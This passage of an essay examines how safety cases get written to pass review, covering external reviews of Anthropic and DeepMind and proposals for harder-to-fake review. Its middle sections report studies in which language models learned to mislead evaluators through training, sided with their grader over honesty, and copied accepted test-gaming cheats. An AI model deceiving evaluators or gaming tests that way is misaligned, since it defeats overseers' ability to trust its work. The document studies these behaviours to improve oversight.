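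This doesn't contradict METR's remark, which was about public use of the model. But it shows that "no known incidents" is reassuring only to the extent that someone has looked for them. In its 2025 review, METR had advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents for this reason. The episode is also a small example of the benefit Lord Cullen hoped for, since preparing material for an outsider led the company to find a problem in its records.

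Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the March review, and METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections because of information that was not in the risk report. For example, METR learned that an automated check for bad incentives in the model's training tasks had failed to run on 4% of them, and that people had done a basic check of those tasks by hand. METR therefore saw a better argument than the public did, and readers have to trust its account of the difference.

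The harshest verdict came in May, in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers said they did not think Anthropic had adequately supported its February conclusion that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. There are two versions of the review because Anthropic planned to change the report. METR (2026) recommended reading the original, which covers the report as METR first received it. This is good advice for anyone interested in how well developers argue, because a corrected report doesn't show how good the argument was before an outsider improved it.

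The August risk report has had two reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" because they had only the internal version of the report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and it removed nothing from the text. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarized the result in the heading "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

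The November review was part of a much larger project. METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time employees inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, conducted about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. METR therefore had far better grounds for its opinion than in 2025, but its readers could check a smaller part of them.

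One of METR's earlier complaints has become harder to address. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the tests no longer show the limits of their abilities.

One organisation wrote all five reviews, and they all cover one company, which chose to give the reviewers access. The reviews show little about developers that publish less.

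### Immature methods or writing for acceptance?

The outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case thought its gaps reflected the current state of the field, and they did not accuse anyone of writing it to get it accepted. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument and its tests, and found it unusually open about its own weaknesses. DeepMind had already noted ten of the 20 defeaters they listed, which someone who only wanted to pass review would be unlikely to do. The main claim was also broader than the evidence for it, whereas authors who fear criticism tend to make their claims narrower.

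Other flaws look more like those of older safety cases written to pass review. Nobody can refute a claim about severe harm if nobody has defined the term. Eleven tests sound more impressive than three. "Threat modelling and examples" fills a box in a diagram, much like a certificate attached to a weak claim. The reviewers also found that DeepMind cited a paper to show that a dangerous model would need situational awareness, without mentioning that the same paper discusses failures that don't require it. One would expect these flaws from an author who wanted acceptance, but also from capable researchers who were writing one of the first safety cases of its kind with no agreed standard to follow.

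The reviewers could not tell whether anyone's approval depended on the safety case. DeepMind cited it in the document it published about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but described its approach to this risk as exploratory in a later safety framework. The reviewers listed possible purposes ranging from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. If the safety case was only research, no approval depended on it, but if executives relied on it to approve the model, the gaps were serious whatever the authors' motives were.

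The evidence about Anthropic is also mixed. Reviewers have described two factual mistakes. The one about training pressure made Anthropic's argument look stronger, while the other, in a test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention, made it look weaker. Anthropic told METR privately that the test had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. A developer that cared only about approval would have had good reason to catch that second mistake before publishing.

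In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic essentially concedes several of his objections in its August report but keeps its conclusions. The report does list as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes, a possibility METR had already raised twice. Listing a doubt is better than hiding it, but readers should be able to see how much it lowered the company's confidence. Anthropic did raise its rating for this kind of risk in the report, though it cited the cybersecurity incidents.

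### Evidence that could tell them apart

Most of the flaws that reviewers have found so far are about equally likely under both explanations, so finding more of the same kind won't settle the question. It would help to look for things that one explanation predicts and the other doesn't:

| What to examine | If the methods are immature | If the authors want acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that are cheap to fix | They disappear once somebody points them out. | They remain wherever fixing them would threaten the conclusion. |
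| Doubts inside the company | The report includes the doubts that staff raised. | Staff raised serious doubts that the report leaves out. |
| Factual mistakes | They fall in both directions. | Most of them favour approval. |
| Response to criticism | The authors run new tests or become less confident. | The authors change the wording and stay as confident. |
| Similar work that needs no approval | It has the same flaws. | It is more candid. |

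Flaws that take little work to fix are probably the easiest place to start. Nobody yet knows how to prove that a model isn't hiding an ability, so we learn little about a developer when its safety case fails to prove it. Defining severe harm, by contrast, might take an afternoon. DeepMind may not have thought of it in 2025. If the company's next safety case on scheming still has no definition after a published review asked for one, inexperience will be a much less convincing excuse.

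Doubts inside the company would be the most telling evidence, because they can also distinguish seeking approval from confirmation bias. An overconfident author also makes mistakes that favour approval, but sincerely believes what she writes. In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave could compare the open hazards in BAE Systems' log with what the company told its customer. The equivalent for an AI developer would be to compare the published report with earlier drafts, staff messages and records of tests that the report doesn't mention. METR's plan to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers was a step towards this, but a single interview could not reveal much.

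Comparing similar work is harder, because a research memo and a risk report differ in many ways besides whether they need approval. A change in the law might provide a better comparison. If a government began to require approval for new models, and developers' reports then became longer and more confident while the tests behind them stayed the same, immature methods would not explain the change.

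Reviewers could start recording how developers respond to criticism now. The number of significant issues in METR's 2025 review fell from six in the draft to three in the final version, but those totals don't show how many disappeared because Anthropic found new evidence and how many because it rewrote a sentence. In its March 2026 review, METR began marking the issues it had dropped or downgraded after private correspondence. If it also recorded whether Anthropic had supplied evidence, changed a practice or only changed the text, a few years of reviews would show how the company usually responds.

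## What changes when AI systems write or review the argument?

When people write a safety case, outsiders can only infer whether they were aiming at acceptance from their drafts, messages and replies to criticism. An AI model's behaviour is easier to test, because researchers can copy the model, change what it has learned about its reviewers and compare the results. This matters because developers train models partly on approval. People or programs score a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. If the scorer can't always tell a correct answer from a convincing one, training can push a model towards acceptance, just as a deadline pushes the clifftop engineer towards polishing.

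### Wrong answers that became more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way of training models on people's ratings. Rating every answer by hand is too expensive, so developers usually train a second model, the *reward model*, to imitate the ratings. The researchers gave a model two kinds of task. In one, it answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, it wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether the program worked and could run their own tests.

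Training hardly improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of its wrong answers:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for this task | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, general-purpose reward model | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They still used the full three minutes on the questions, and they spent slightly longer on the programs. The trained model invented more believable evidence and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test that an evaluator wrote.

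A later check of the code weakened this evidence. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training software cut the passages so short that about 87% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and that the reward model never saw the passage. When the replicators fixed both problems and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and used no human evaluators. Wen and colleagues told them that the original limits were deliberate, since real reviewers often can't check everything either.

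The original experiment is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it's still useful for thinking about safety cases. The model usually couldn't know the answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so the model could raise its score only by being more persuasive. A consultant who has never seen the aircraft is in much the same position when writing for a reviewer who reads only the report.

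### Changing what the grader wants

A model that does what its developer wants is usually also rewarded by its *grader*, the program that scores its work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated what the developer wants from what the grader rewards by training copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, the grader rewarded honesty, while OpenAI's leaders preferred finishing the task. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

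Højmark and colleagues did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. An early version broke its promise 40% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time when they described one that rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial coding style choices, but their choices between users and OpenAI's leaders changed much less.

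This experiment keeps the author and the task the same and changes only what the author believes about the people it answers to, which nobody could have done with the people who wrote the Nimrod safety case. It is good evidence that a model can come to aim at getting its work accepted, and that more training can strengthen that aim. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the coding tasks they tested, and the model versions they used had not had the safety training that developers normally add before release.

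### Copying a cheat that passed

Authors often start from the last safety case that a reviewer accepted, and AI agents can similarly copy a cheat that they have seen accepted. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code merely to satisfy a test, and to report any task they couldn't complete. When working alone, 7% of agents cheated, but 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

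When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, though they hadn't seen another agent do it. Rejecting cheats didn't stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, perhaps because agents can learn how to pass the test even from rejected code.

Most of these experiments used a single OpenAI model, and the results varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The effect also depended on what the agent could see. In one continuous conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. A company that gives a drafting model its archive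 of accepted safety cases may therefore be passing on their tricks along with their good arguments.

### How far do these results carry over?

All three studies used short tasks, and Wen and Vaid could check each answer against a key. A safety case has no key, which makes it harder to correct a model that has learned to be convincing. But a safety reviewer has weeks and can visit the site, so she should be harder to fool than someone with three minutes to read a long passage. We can learn almost nothing from the percentages about how often an AI-written safety case would mislead her.

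None of these researchers trained a model on whether safety cases were accepted. A model that drafts one today has tendencies learned from other tasks, and it isn't rewarded if the case passes. But the company using it can still select for acceptance, even if the model isn't aiming for it, for example by asking for 20 drafts and submitting the most convincing, or by keeping whichever instructions produced the last case that passed.

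### AI-written safety cases

*Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of AI drafting on a realistic document at Idaho National Laboratory, an American nuclear research centre. The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to draft a chapter about a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor from the project's engineering documents. Nuclear safety analysts found the draft wordy and repetitive. Sections often described what they should contain instead of providing it. The draft also gave a power of 600 megawatts, although the test facility takes reactors of up to 20 megawatts, and included emergency cooling and boric acid systems from other kinds of reactor. The Nimrod safety case contained the same kind of mistake when it credited the aircraft with fire suppression it didn't have.

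Even so, the analysts estimated, without timing it, that the draft could save about half the time needed to write the document by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues blamed many of the faults on the old model and on gaps in the source documents, and current models would probably avoid many of them. They also count it in the tool's favour that the team producing the draft was not made up of nuclear safety specialists. Drafting without specialists saves experts' time, but it also lets people who don't understand a reactor produce a plausible account of its safety.

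AI-written arguments are less reliable when they aren't based closely on the project's own documents. In the Idaho trial, when a setting let the software use loosely related passages, it included features that many nuclear plants have, such as secondary control centres, with no clear basis in this project's documents. *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026) describes a similar problem in industry, where most tools rely on the model's training instead of product documents and so produce arguments that are correct in form but unsound or factually wrong. A reviewer who checks mainly for completeness and format would pass many of these arguments.

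*People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (Bloomfield, 2025) argued that some of the struggle is useful, because people come to understand a system by working out why it is safe. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a NASA survey, went further and said that thinking is the hard part and cannot be automated. That seems less certain now that models do so much difficult technical work. But even if a model analysed every hazard perfectly, the platform's operators would still have to work through the analysis themselves to learn what Lord Cullen hoped they would.

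### AI as a critic

Finding defeaters may be a better use of AI than drafting, because a wrong suggestion wastes some of the reviewer's time but doesn't make the system look safer. In an early test on two systems, *CoDefeater* (Gohar and Lutz, 2024) found that models could suggest both known defeaters and plausible new ones. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini Pro to list defeaters for a real project. Both models named many of the same main risks, and each added some the other missed. They did not find the defeater he considered most important, though they found its general category. He thought the exercise helped him understand the project, but warned that a long list can obscure the key issues and replace thinking.

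Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on using language models for safety cases and similar arguments, and eight of them tested how well this worked. They concluded that none of this evidence showed that the models were effective. In one study, a model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had found in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. But such examples came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating its training data. Using newer models doesn't remove this objection, since their training data probably includes more of the published examples. Graydon and Lehman added that a checklist of common defeaters might help people just as much.

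Models have also reviewed whole cases. In *LLMs as Judges*, four models from 2024 and early 2025 produced 960 reviews of four published cases, and one of the researchers rated the reviews. The models did best at checking form, such as whether two claims had the same label. They struggled most to judge whether the argument and evidence were sufficient, because they didn't have the documents the cases cited. One model correctly noticed that a claim about a drug pump giving too large a dose had no support, while another wrongly said that a supported claim had none. All four models missed some unfinished claims.

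Today's models would probably catch more of these. But no model can judge a load test from a certificate marked only "passed", so a model's usefulness depends heavily on what the author gives it.

### When text costs almost nothing

Authors already had good reasons to add pages, and AI removes most of the work that held them back. In the earlier example, the clifftop engineer spent half an hour on a page about lightning to avoid a small chance of a £50,000 delay. If his time costs £60 an hour, the page is worth writing when that chance is above about one in 1,700. If a model drafts the page and he spends one minute on it, the threshold falls to one in 50,000. Many more topics then seem worth a page, and he reads each page less carefully.

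Reading gets cheaper too. People needed months for the review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, while a model can read thousands of pages in much less time. But somebody still has to check what it reports. Suppose that an AI reader flags one possible problem for every 20 pages, that it flags 90% of real contradictions, and that the reviewer needs 15 minutes to check each flag. In 40 hours she can check 160 flags, which she picks at random if there are more. These figures are invented, and the reviewer without AI reads at three minutes a page, as before:

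| Length of the case | Chance that she reads both contradictory pages without AI | Flags from the AI reader | Chance that she checks the flag for that contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 pages | 0.16 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 4,000 pages | 0.04 | 200 | 0.72 |
| 8,000 pages | 0.01 | 400 | 0.36 |

AI helps the reviewer a great deal whatever the length of the safety case, especially in finding contradictions between distant pages. But if AI makes drafting so easy that the case doubles from 4,000 pages to 8,000, she loses half of that benefit. Extra pages still help a weak argument pass review, because she now has to spend time on the false alarms they produce.

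An AI model helps a reviewer most when the reviewer can give it the raw material behind the report, such as test records and the hazard log. With that material, a model could have found the Nimrod's open hazards in minutes. A model helps much less with a hazard that nobody wrote down.

### When author and reviewer miss the same things

Suppose the author's model and the reviewer's model each miss 20% of hazards. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of hazards get past both. But if the two models learned from similar material, the reviewer's model might miss 80% of the hazards that the author's model missed. Then 16% of hazards get past both, and the reviewer may feel reassured because the two models agree.

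There is some evidence that models share weaknesses. The four models in *LLMs as Judges* had similar strengths and faults, although their scores for the same cases hardly agreed. That disagreement doesn't show that they would miss different hazards. Bloomfield also warned that models trained on similar data don't give independent opinions.

This makes it hard to estimate how much two models have missed. Bloomfield tried a method that biologists use to count fish. If two models each list 30 defeaters and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60. Together the lists contain 45 different defeaters, so about 15 remain to be found. Using his own rough figures, Bloomfield estimated a total of about 70 from a list of 40, though he called the result "not meaningful". The method assumes that the lists are independent. If there are another 40 defeaters that neither model could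 ever find, the estimate is still 60.

Authors with access to the reviewer's model can also test drafts on it. Suppose the model flags a weak passage about the bolts nine times in ten. An author who tries 20 different wordings has an 88% chance of finding at least one that gets through (1 − 0.9²⁰, if each attempt is independent), without touching a bolt. Another author could use the same model to find out what is wrong, and lift the caps as soon as its feedback mentions rust. Both can then submit a passage that the model doesn't flag.

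## Can review be designed so that passing it requires finding hazards?

A reviewer's AI model sees only the text that authors submit, so a reviewer would do better to ask for evidence that nobody could produce without inspecting the system itself. Since the Nimrod fire, engineers and regulators have proposed many changes to how people write and review safety cases. A useful test of each proposal is how easily an author could comply with it without looking for any hazards.

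### Haddon-Cave's Risk Cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep safety cases but rename them "Risk Cases", so that people would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Each aircraft type would have one short case for its whole life, backed by a single risk register. The cases would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite (SHAPED).

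Of Haddon-Cave's principles, "Home-grown" changes the incentive most. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to write the cases themselves instead of paying industry to do it, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. A contractor benefits when a case is signed off, while a crew member who overlooks a fire hazard may die in the fire. The evidence for involving crew and maintainers is mostly testimony. For example, senior railway executives told Lord Cullen's Ladbroke Grove inquiry that they had been surprised by how valuable their employees' input was. But writing the case in-house doesn't guarantee that it will be sound, since the ministry's own project team rated the Nimrod's fatal hazard as tolerable. Haddon-Cave also wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, which would give the regulator a reason to find the case adequate.

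Most of the other principles describe the document, so they take little work to satisfy. A good editor could have made the Nimrod safety case succinct and easy to understand without examining the aircraft. This would still have helped, because readers can spot gaps more easily in a short, clear document.

John McDermid and Tim Kelly at York suggested that people writing safety cases should argue that the risks are controlled, rather than that the system is safe, and say where the system still needs work. Haddon-Cave endorsed this suggestion, which is harder to satisfy by editing. If a safety case for a 30-year-old aircraft lists nothing that needs work, a reviewer has good reason to be suspicious.

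### What the military regulator adopted

The Military Aviation Authority kept the name "safety case" and still defines it as an argument that the system is safe, but it made a named senior person responsible for each case once the aircraft is in service. It found that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence, with no coherent argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The teams that bought and supported the equipment often ran the safety case work. These problems led the regulator to commission research, which reported in October 2016, seven years after Haddon-Cave's Review. The ministry adopted only some of his ideas, so this isn't a clean test of them, but it suggests that a famous accident and a new regulator weren't enough to fix these problems.

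The regulator's later manual deliberately gives authors open questions rather than a template they could fill in "with minimal critical analysis". Which hazard controls are likely to be weak, and how much depends on them? Which safety requirements has the project dropped, and what do the future operators think about that? Does anyone use the aircraft differently from how its designers intended? An honest answer to the last question would have revealed that Nimrod crews used the hot-air duct throughout flight.

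Asking authors to identify weak controls is a good change because an author who names none now looks careless. However, an author can still satisfy the request by naming a minor weakness that somebody is already fixing.

The regulator also reviews the case at several stages, starting before the ministry has chosen a design, when problems are still cheap to fix. According to the manual, these early meetings help both sides understand what the regulator considers acceptable. That saves honest authors a lot of wasted work, but it also helps an author who wants to polish the case. The owner of the case can choose who provides independent assurance, as long as commercial, peer or rank pressures don't unduly influence the assessor. An owner who wants an easy review can therefore look for someone agreeable who meets this condition.

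### Starting from how the system could be unsafe

Hawkins thinks safety cases need a better process more than they need new diagrams or software. In his method, authors build the argument one level at a time. After each level they stop and look for significant challenges to what they have just written. They can respond in five ways:

- rebut the challenge
- change the system or the argument
- give reasons to trust the evidence
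- argue that people will operate the system in the required way
- set up monitoring to find out whether the challenge is true

Safety case authors keep a record of the challenges they have answered, so a reviewer can see what they considered. Independent reviewers then look for challenges the authors missed.

In his insulin pump example, experience with earlier pumps shows that some patients are allergic to the materials, so the authors add this hazard to the log and a new branch to the argument. Another challenge is that the log might still be missing hazards. They respond partly by giving users a way to report new ones, and partly by arguing that qualified people followed a rigorous process. The experience with earlier pumps was much more useful than the argument about process because it pointed to a particular hazard.

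Hawkins expects authors to benefit from finding problems early, before a project has committed itself to a design. This gives even a manager who cares only about the schedule a reason to look for hazards. An engineer with a finished railing and one week left would benefit little. The evidence so far is also thin, because Hawkins has shown the method only on his own simplified example and leaves trials by independent developers for later.

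An author can easily game the method, because authors choose their own challenges and judge their own rebuttals. Hawkins sensibly tells them not to collect trivial challenges and accepts that some levels of an argument will have no significant ones, but this also allows an author who never looked for any to report that there were none.

### Recorded defeaters and counter-cases

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby go further by making the search for defeaters a required part of the safety case, like the hazard log. The people writing the case have to record each doubt and how they dealt with it. They can accept a case that still has doubts, but only if they have identified and examined those doubts and consciously decided to live with them.

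Bloomfield and Rushby also want evidence that can distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure they recommend is

[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. The result is near zero for weak evidence and near one for strong evidence. Suppose a sound railing would pass the load test near the car park 98% of the time. A railing with rusted bolts on the headland would pass it 95% of the time, because nobody tests the headland. The measure is 0.03/1.93, or about 0.02. If the engineer tests 12 posts on the headland instead, and a rusted railing would pass only 10% of the time, it rises to 0.88/1.08, or about 0.81. These numbers are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "low" and "high" to numbers. Either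 way, the engineer no longer gets credit for a test that was bound to succeed.

They give the example of a claim that a system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures along the way, so they replace this with a claim of N successes in a row and no other failures. An author whose system passed on the third attempt can't truthfully make the new claim.

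Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest having a different team write a counter-case against the main claim. That team needs only one strong defeater to succeed, and it has no reason to protect the original argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* similarly recommends "safety-case red-teamers" from outside the company, whose goal is to find flaws. Both proposals change the incentives, because someone now succeeds by finding a hazard.

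There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Bloomfield and Rushby reported "some success" in training engineers and managers, and left the usefulness of counter-cases for later evaluation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes three counter-cases written with the method, so it is at least practical. The reviewers found that weighing the evidence formally made them think harder, but that the results were "not directly useful". No second team gave the same safety case an ordinary review, so we don't know how many of the problems that would have found.

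Authors can weaken a counter-case by choosing a friendly team, or by giving a good team two days and half the documents. The team might also pad its list with irrelevant objections to show it has been busy.

### A routine list of weak defeaters

The most serious objection to all these proposals is that authors can turn any new requirement into another form to fill in. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that the search for defeaters could become a compliance exercise. They use the term "defeater hacking" for leaving out, misclassifying or selectively including defeaters to make an argument look robust. They also found that several published defeaters amounted to "Unless it doesn't work", which is too vague to be useful.

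*Assurance 2.0* may even encourage this. Bloomfield and Rushby say that confidence in a case should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters its authors have dealt with. This gives an author a reason to list many doubts that are easy to answer. The clifftop engineer could write that the testing company might be unqualified, attach its certificate, and mark the defeater as resolved. He could add dozens of similar defeaters without mentioning rust, and an AI model could write them in a minute.

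Gohar and colleagues propose a standard card for each defeater. Whoever fills it in writes down what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how the team has dealt with it, including any remaining risk. They based the card on 16 criteria drawn from 46 papers. In one example, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. Its safety argument assumed that more sensors made the drone more reliable, but in glare or partial cloud the sensors could disagree, and the drone switched between avoiding an obstacle and ignoring it. It reacted late in two of eight test flights. The card records that the proposed fix isn't available on every model of drone.

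This is far better than "unless the sensors fail", but the card is also a form. Its makers filled it in themselves for both published case studies, and they have not yet studied how other people use it.

Some boxes on the card are much harder to fake than others. Anyone can write a plausible sentence under "limitations", but an author who writes that the drone reacted late in two of eight flights has to expect the reviewer to ask for the flight records. A reviewer could therefore ignore the number of defeaters and ask for the three most damaging ones, each with a fact learned from the system itself. To fake these, the author would have to invent test results, which is fraud rather than polishing.

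Gohar and colleagues also suggest drawing defeaters from logs and past failures, and having third parties assess them. Both would take some of the choice away from the author.

### Writing the reviewer's list first

A reviewer can go further by listing the hazards herself before she reads the author's list. The external reviewers of DeepMind's safety case recommend this. They also recommend that reviewers work alone before they meet, so that neither the developer nor their colleagues influence which hazards they think of. But they had read the safety case before doing their own analysis, and had no full hazard analysis from DeepMind to compare it with, so the most valuable part of the proposal is still untested.

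An invented example shows why it might work. The reviewer visits the clifftop path and writes down ten serious hazards. An engineer who has searched properly has an 80% chance of having found each, while one who spent his time polishing the document has a 40% chance. She sends back any safety case that covers fewer than seven of the ten, however it is worded. If the chances are independent, the careful engineer passes 88% of the time and the other about 5% of the time.

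In reality the difference would be smaller, since everybody thinks of the obvious hazards and nobody thinks of some others. Authors could also adapt in three ways:

- They could list 300 hazards, most of them copied from other cases, to cover whatever she might write. She can prevent this by counting only the 15 they consider most serious.
- They could learn what she usually lists. This is a particular danger if she gets her list from an AI model that they can use too, so she should get most of it from the site and from the people who work there.
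- They could wait for her list and simply add whatever they had missed, leaving her to do their search for them.

The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022) tells inspectors to make sure that operators deal with the causes of persistent problems in safety cases and not just the symptoms. If an engineer missed rust, for example, the reviewer should ask how he looked for hazards, and have him look again, before she accepts a new paragraph about rust.

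### Skill, time and live questions

A reviewer can make passing depend on finding hazards only if she understands the system and has enough time. The DeepMind reviewers completed only one round of comments and don't know how many rounds a full review would need. Authors can exploit a shortage of time by submitting the safety case just before a deadline. The reviewer can guard against this by starting the review period only when she has everything she asked for.

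Reviewers with limited time may do best to talk to the people responsible. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that a good safety case used to be evidence that its authors understood the system, but that it is weaker evidence when AI can write one. They propose that decision-makers should have to show that they understand the decision and how it was framed, the system in its setting, and the argument for its safety. For each of these, an assessor would test whether they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise their view. Decision-makers would also have to say what they don't understand and whether it matters.

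Barrett and colleagues devised tests of this kind for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent, but they haven't tried them on anyone. The tests resemble the RAF chief engineer's old habit of cross-examining officers about their aircraft. An AI model could write the decision-maker's statement, but it can't answer questions for them in person. Someone could coach the decision-maker, but a council manager coached well enough to predict what happens to the railing if the warden skips a year of inspections has learned something useful.

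### Forgiving what authors report and fix

None of this helps much if authors are still penalized for being honest. The Office for Nuclear Regulation describes a "good news culture" in some safety cases, where authors play down difficulties or move them into a future plan with no firm dates. A reviewer can reduce the penalty for honesty by promising a quick decision once the author has fixed a reported hazard. Most of the clifftop engineer's penalty came from missing the opening date.

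Forgiveness works only if the reviewer also catches most of the hazards left behind, as in the earlier numerical example. Her own hazard list should help her do this. The evidence that forgiveness works is weak. The DeepMind reviewers recommend a "no-blame safety culture" but did not test its effects.

Authors could abuse the promise by reporting a few small, easily fixed hazards to appear candid while hiding one that is expensive to fix. The reviewer shouldn't give extra credit for the number of hazards reported, or authors will start to leave easy ones in place so they can report them later. It is enough that reporting and fixing a hazard doesn't count against them.

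### Checking old claims against later incidents

A safety case contains many predictions, and later events test some of them without any extra work. The Office for Nuclear Regulation complains that safety cases often don't take proper account of incidents at the same site or elsewhere. Operators usually consider these incidents in long-term periodic reviews, but the regulator wants a more direct link between incidents and safety cases.

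The Nimrod's fuel couplings show how quickly a check against actual leaks could work. At the rate given in the safety case, a fleet that flies 10,000 hours a year (an invented figure) would average one leak per century. Two leaks in the first year should be enough to reopen the case. An author who expects this check has less to gain from an optimistic figure, if they will still be around to answer for it.

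The obvious way to avoid the check is to write vague claims, so reviewers can require authors to say in advance which events would change their minds. It is harder to stop an operator from leaving incidents out of its records, so reviewers also need to hear from the workers who clean up fuel spills. Even then, the check works much better for leaks than for explosions, which are too rare to wait for.

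### Which requirements are hardest to fake?

This comparison is a judgement based on how each proposal works, because nobody has measured these costs:

| Requirement | Cheapest way to comply without looking for hazards | Cost of faking it |
|---|---|---|
| A new name and a shorter document | Hire an editor. | Very low |
| A list of defeaters, or a card for each one | Ask an AI model for 40 and answer them. | Very low |
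| Help from operators | Collect their signatures at a meeting. | Low, unless the reviewer talks to them |
| A counter-case from another team | Choose a friendly team and give it little time. | Low if the author chooses the team, otherwise high |
| Live questions to the decision-maker | Coach them. | Moderate |
| Specific facts from the system | Invent test results. | High, because it is fraud |
| A match with the reviewer's own hazard list | Find out or guess what is on it. | High while the list stays secret |
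| A check against later incidents | Make vague claims or record fewer incidents. | High for precise claims, but the check comes late |

The author completely controls the text of a safety case, so requirements that call only for text are easy to meet. Requirements are harder to meet when they depend on something outside the author's control, such as the condition of the bolts, next year's leaks or a list the reviewer keeps private. These also take more of the reviewer's time, so she should probably save them for the hazards that could kill people.

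### What AI developers and their reviewers could do now

Outside reviewers of AI developers could start writing their own hazard lists now, without any new law. Before opening a risk report, they could list the ways they think the model could cause serious harm and give a dated copy to someone else to keep. They could then publish how much of the list the report covered. A few such comparisons would provide the evidence the proposal lacks.

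A developer could report how many times it ran each important test and the result of each run, as Bloomfield and Rushby's rule about successive successes implies. For each main claim, it could also name an observation that would make it withdraw the claim, then check in the next report whether that observation has been made. This suits AI better than aircraft, because a company like Anthropic publishes a new report every few months and many of its predictions can be checked soon after they are made.

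The executives who approve a model can also penalise staff for reporting hazards. They could reserve two weeks in every release schedule for fixing whatever staff find, so that a late report doesn't automatically delay the launch. They could also answer an outsider's questions about the safety argument without notes. Nobody has tried Barrett and colleagues' tests yet, so the first few sessions should be trials whose results don't decide a release.

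Customers could also be useful reviewers, because they bear some of the risk. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company building a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which developers don't currently provide.

All of this would be voluntary for now, so a developer could stop inviting a reviewer whose list was embarrassing. It could make that harder by agreeing beforehand to let the reviewer publish the list, whatever is on it, except for details that would help an attacker.
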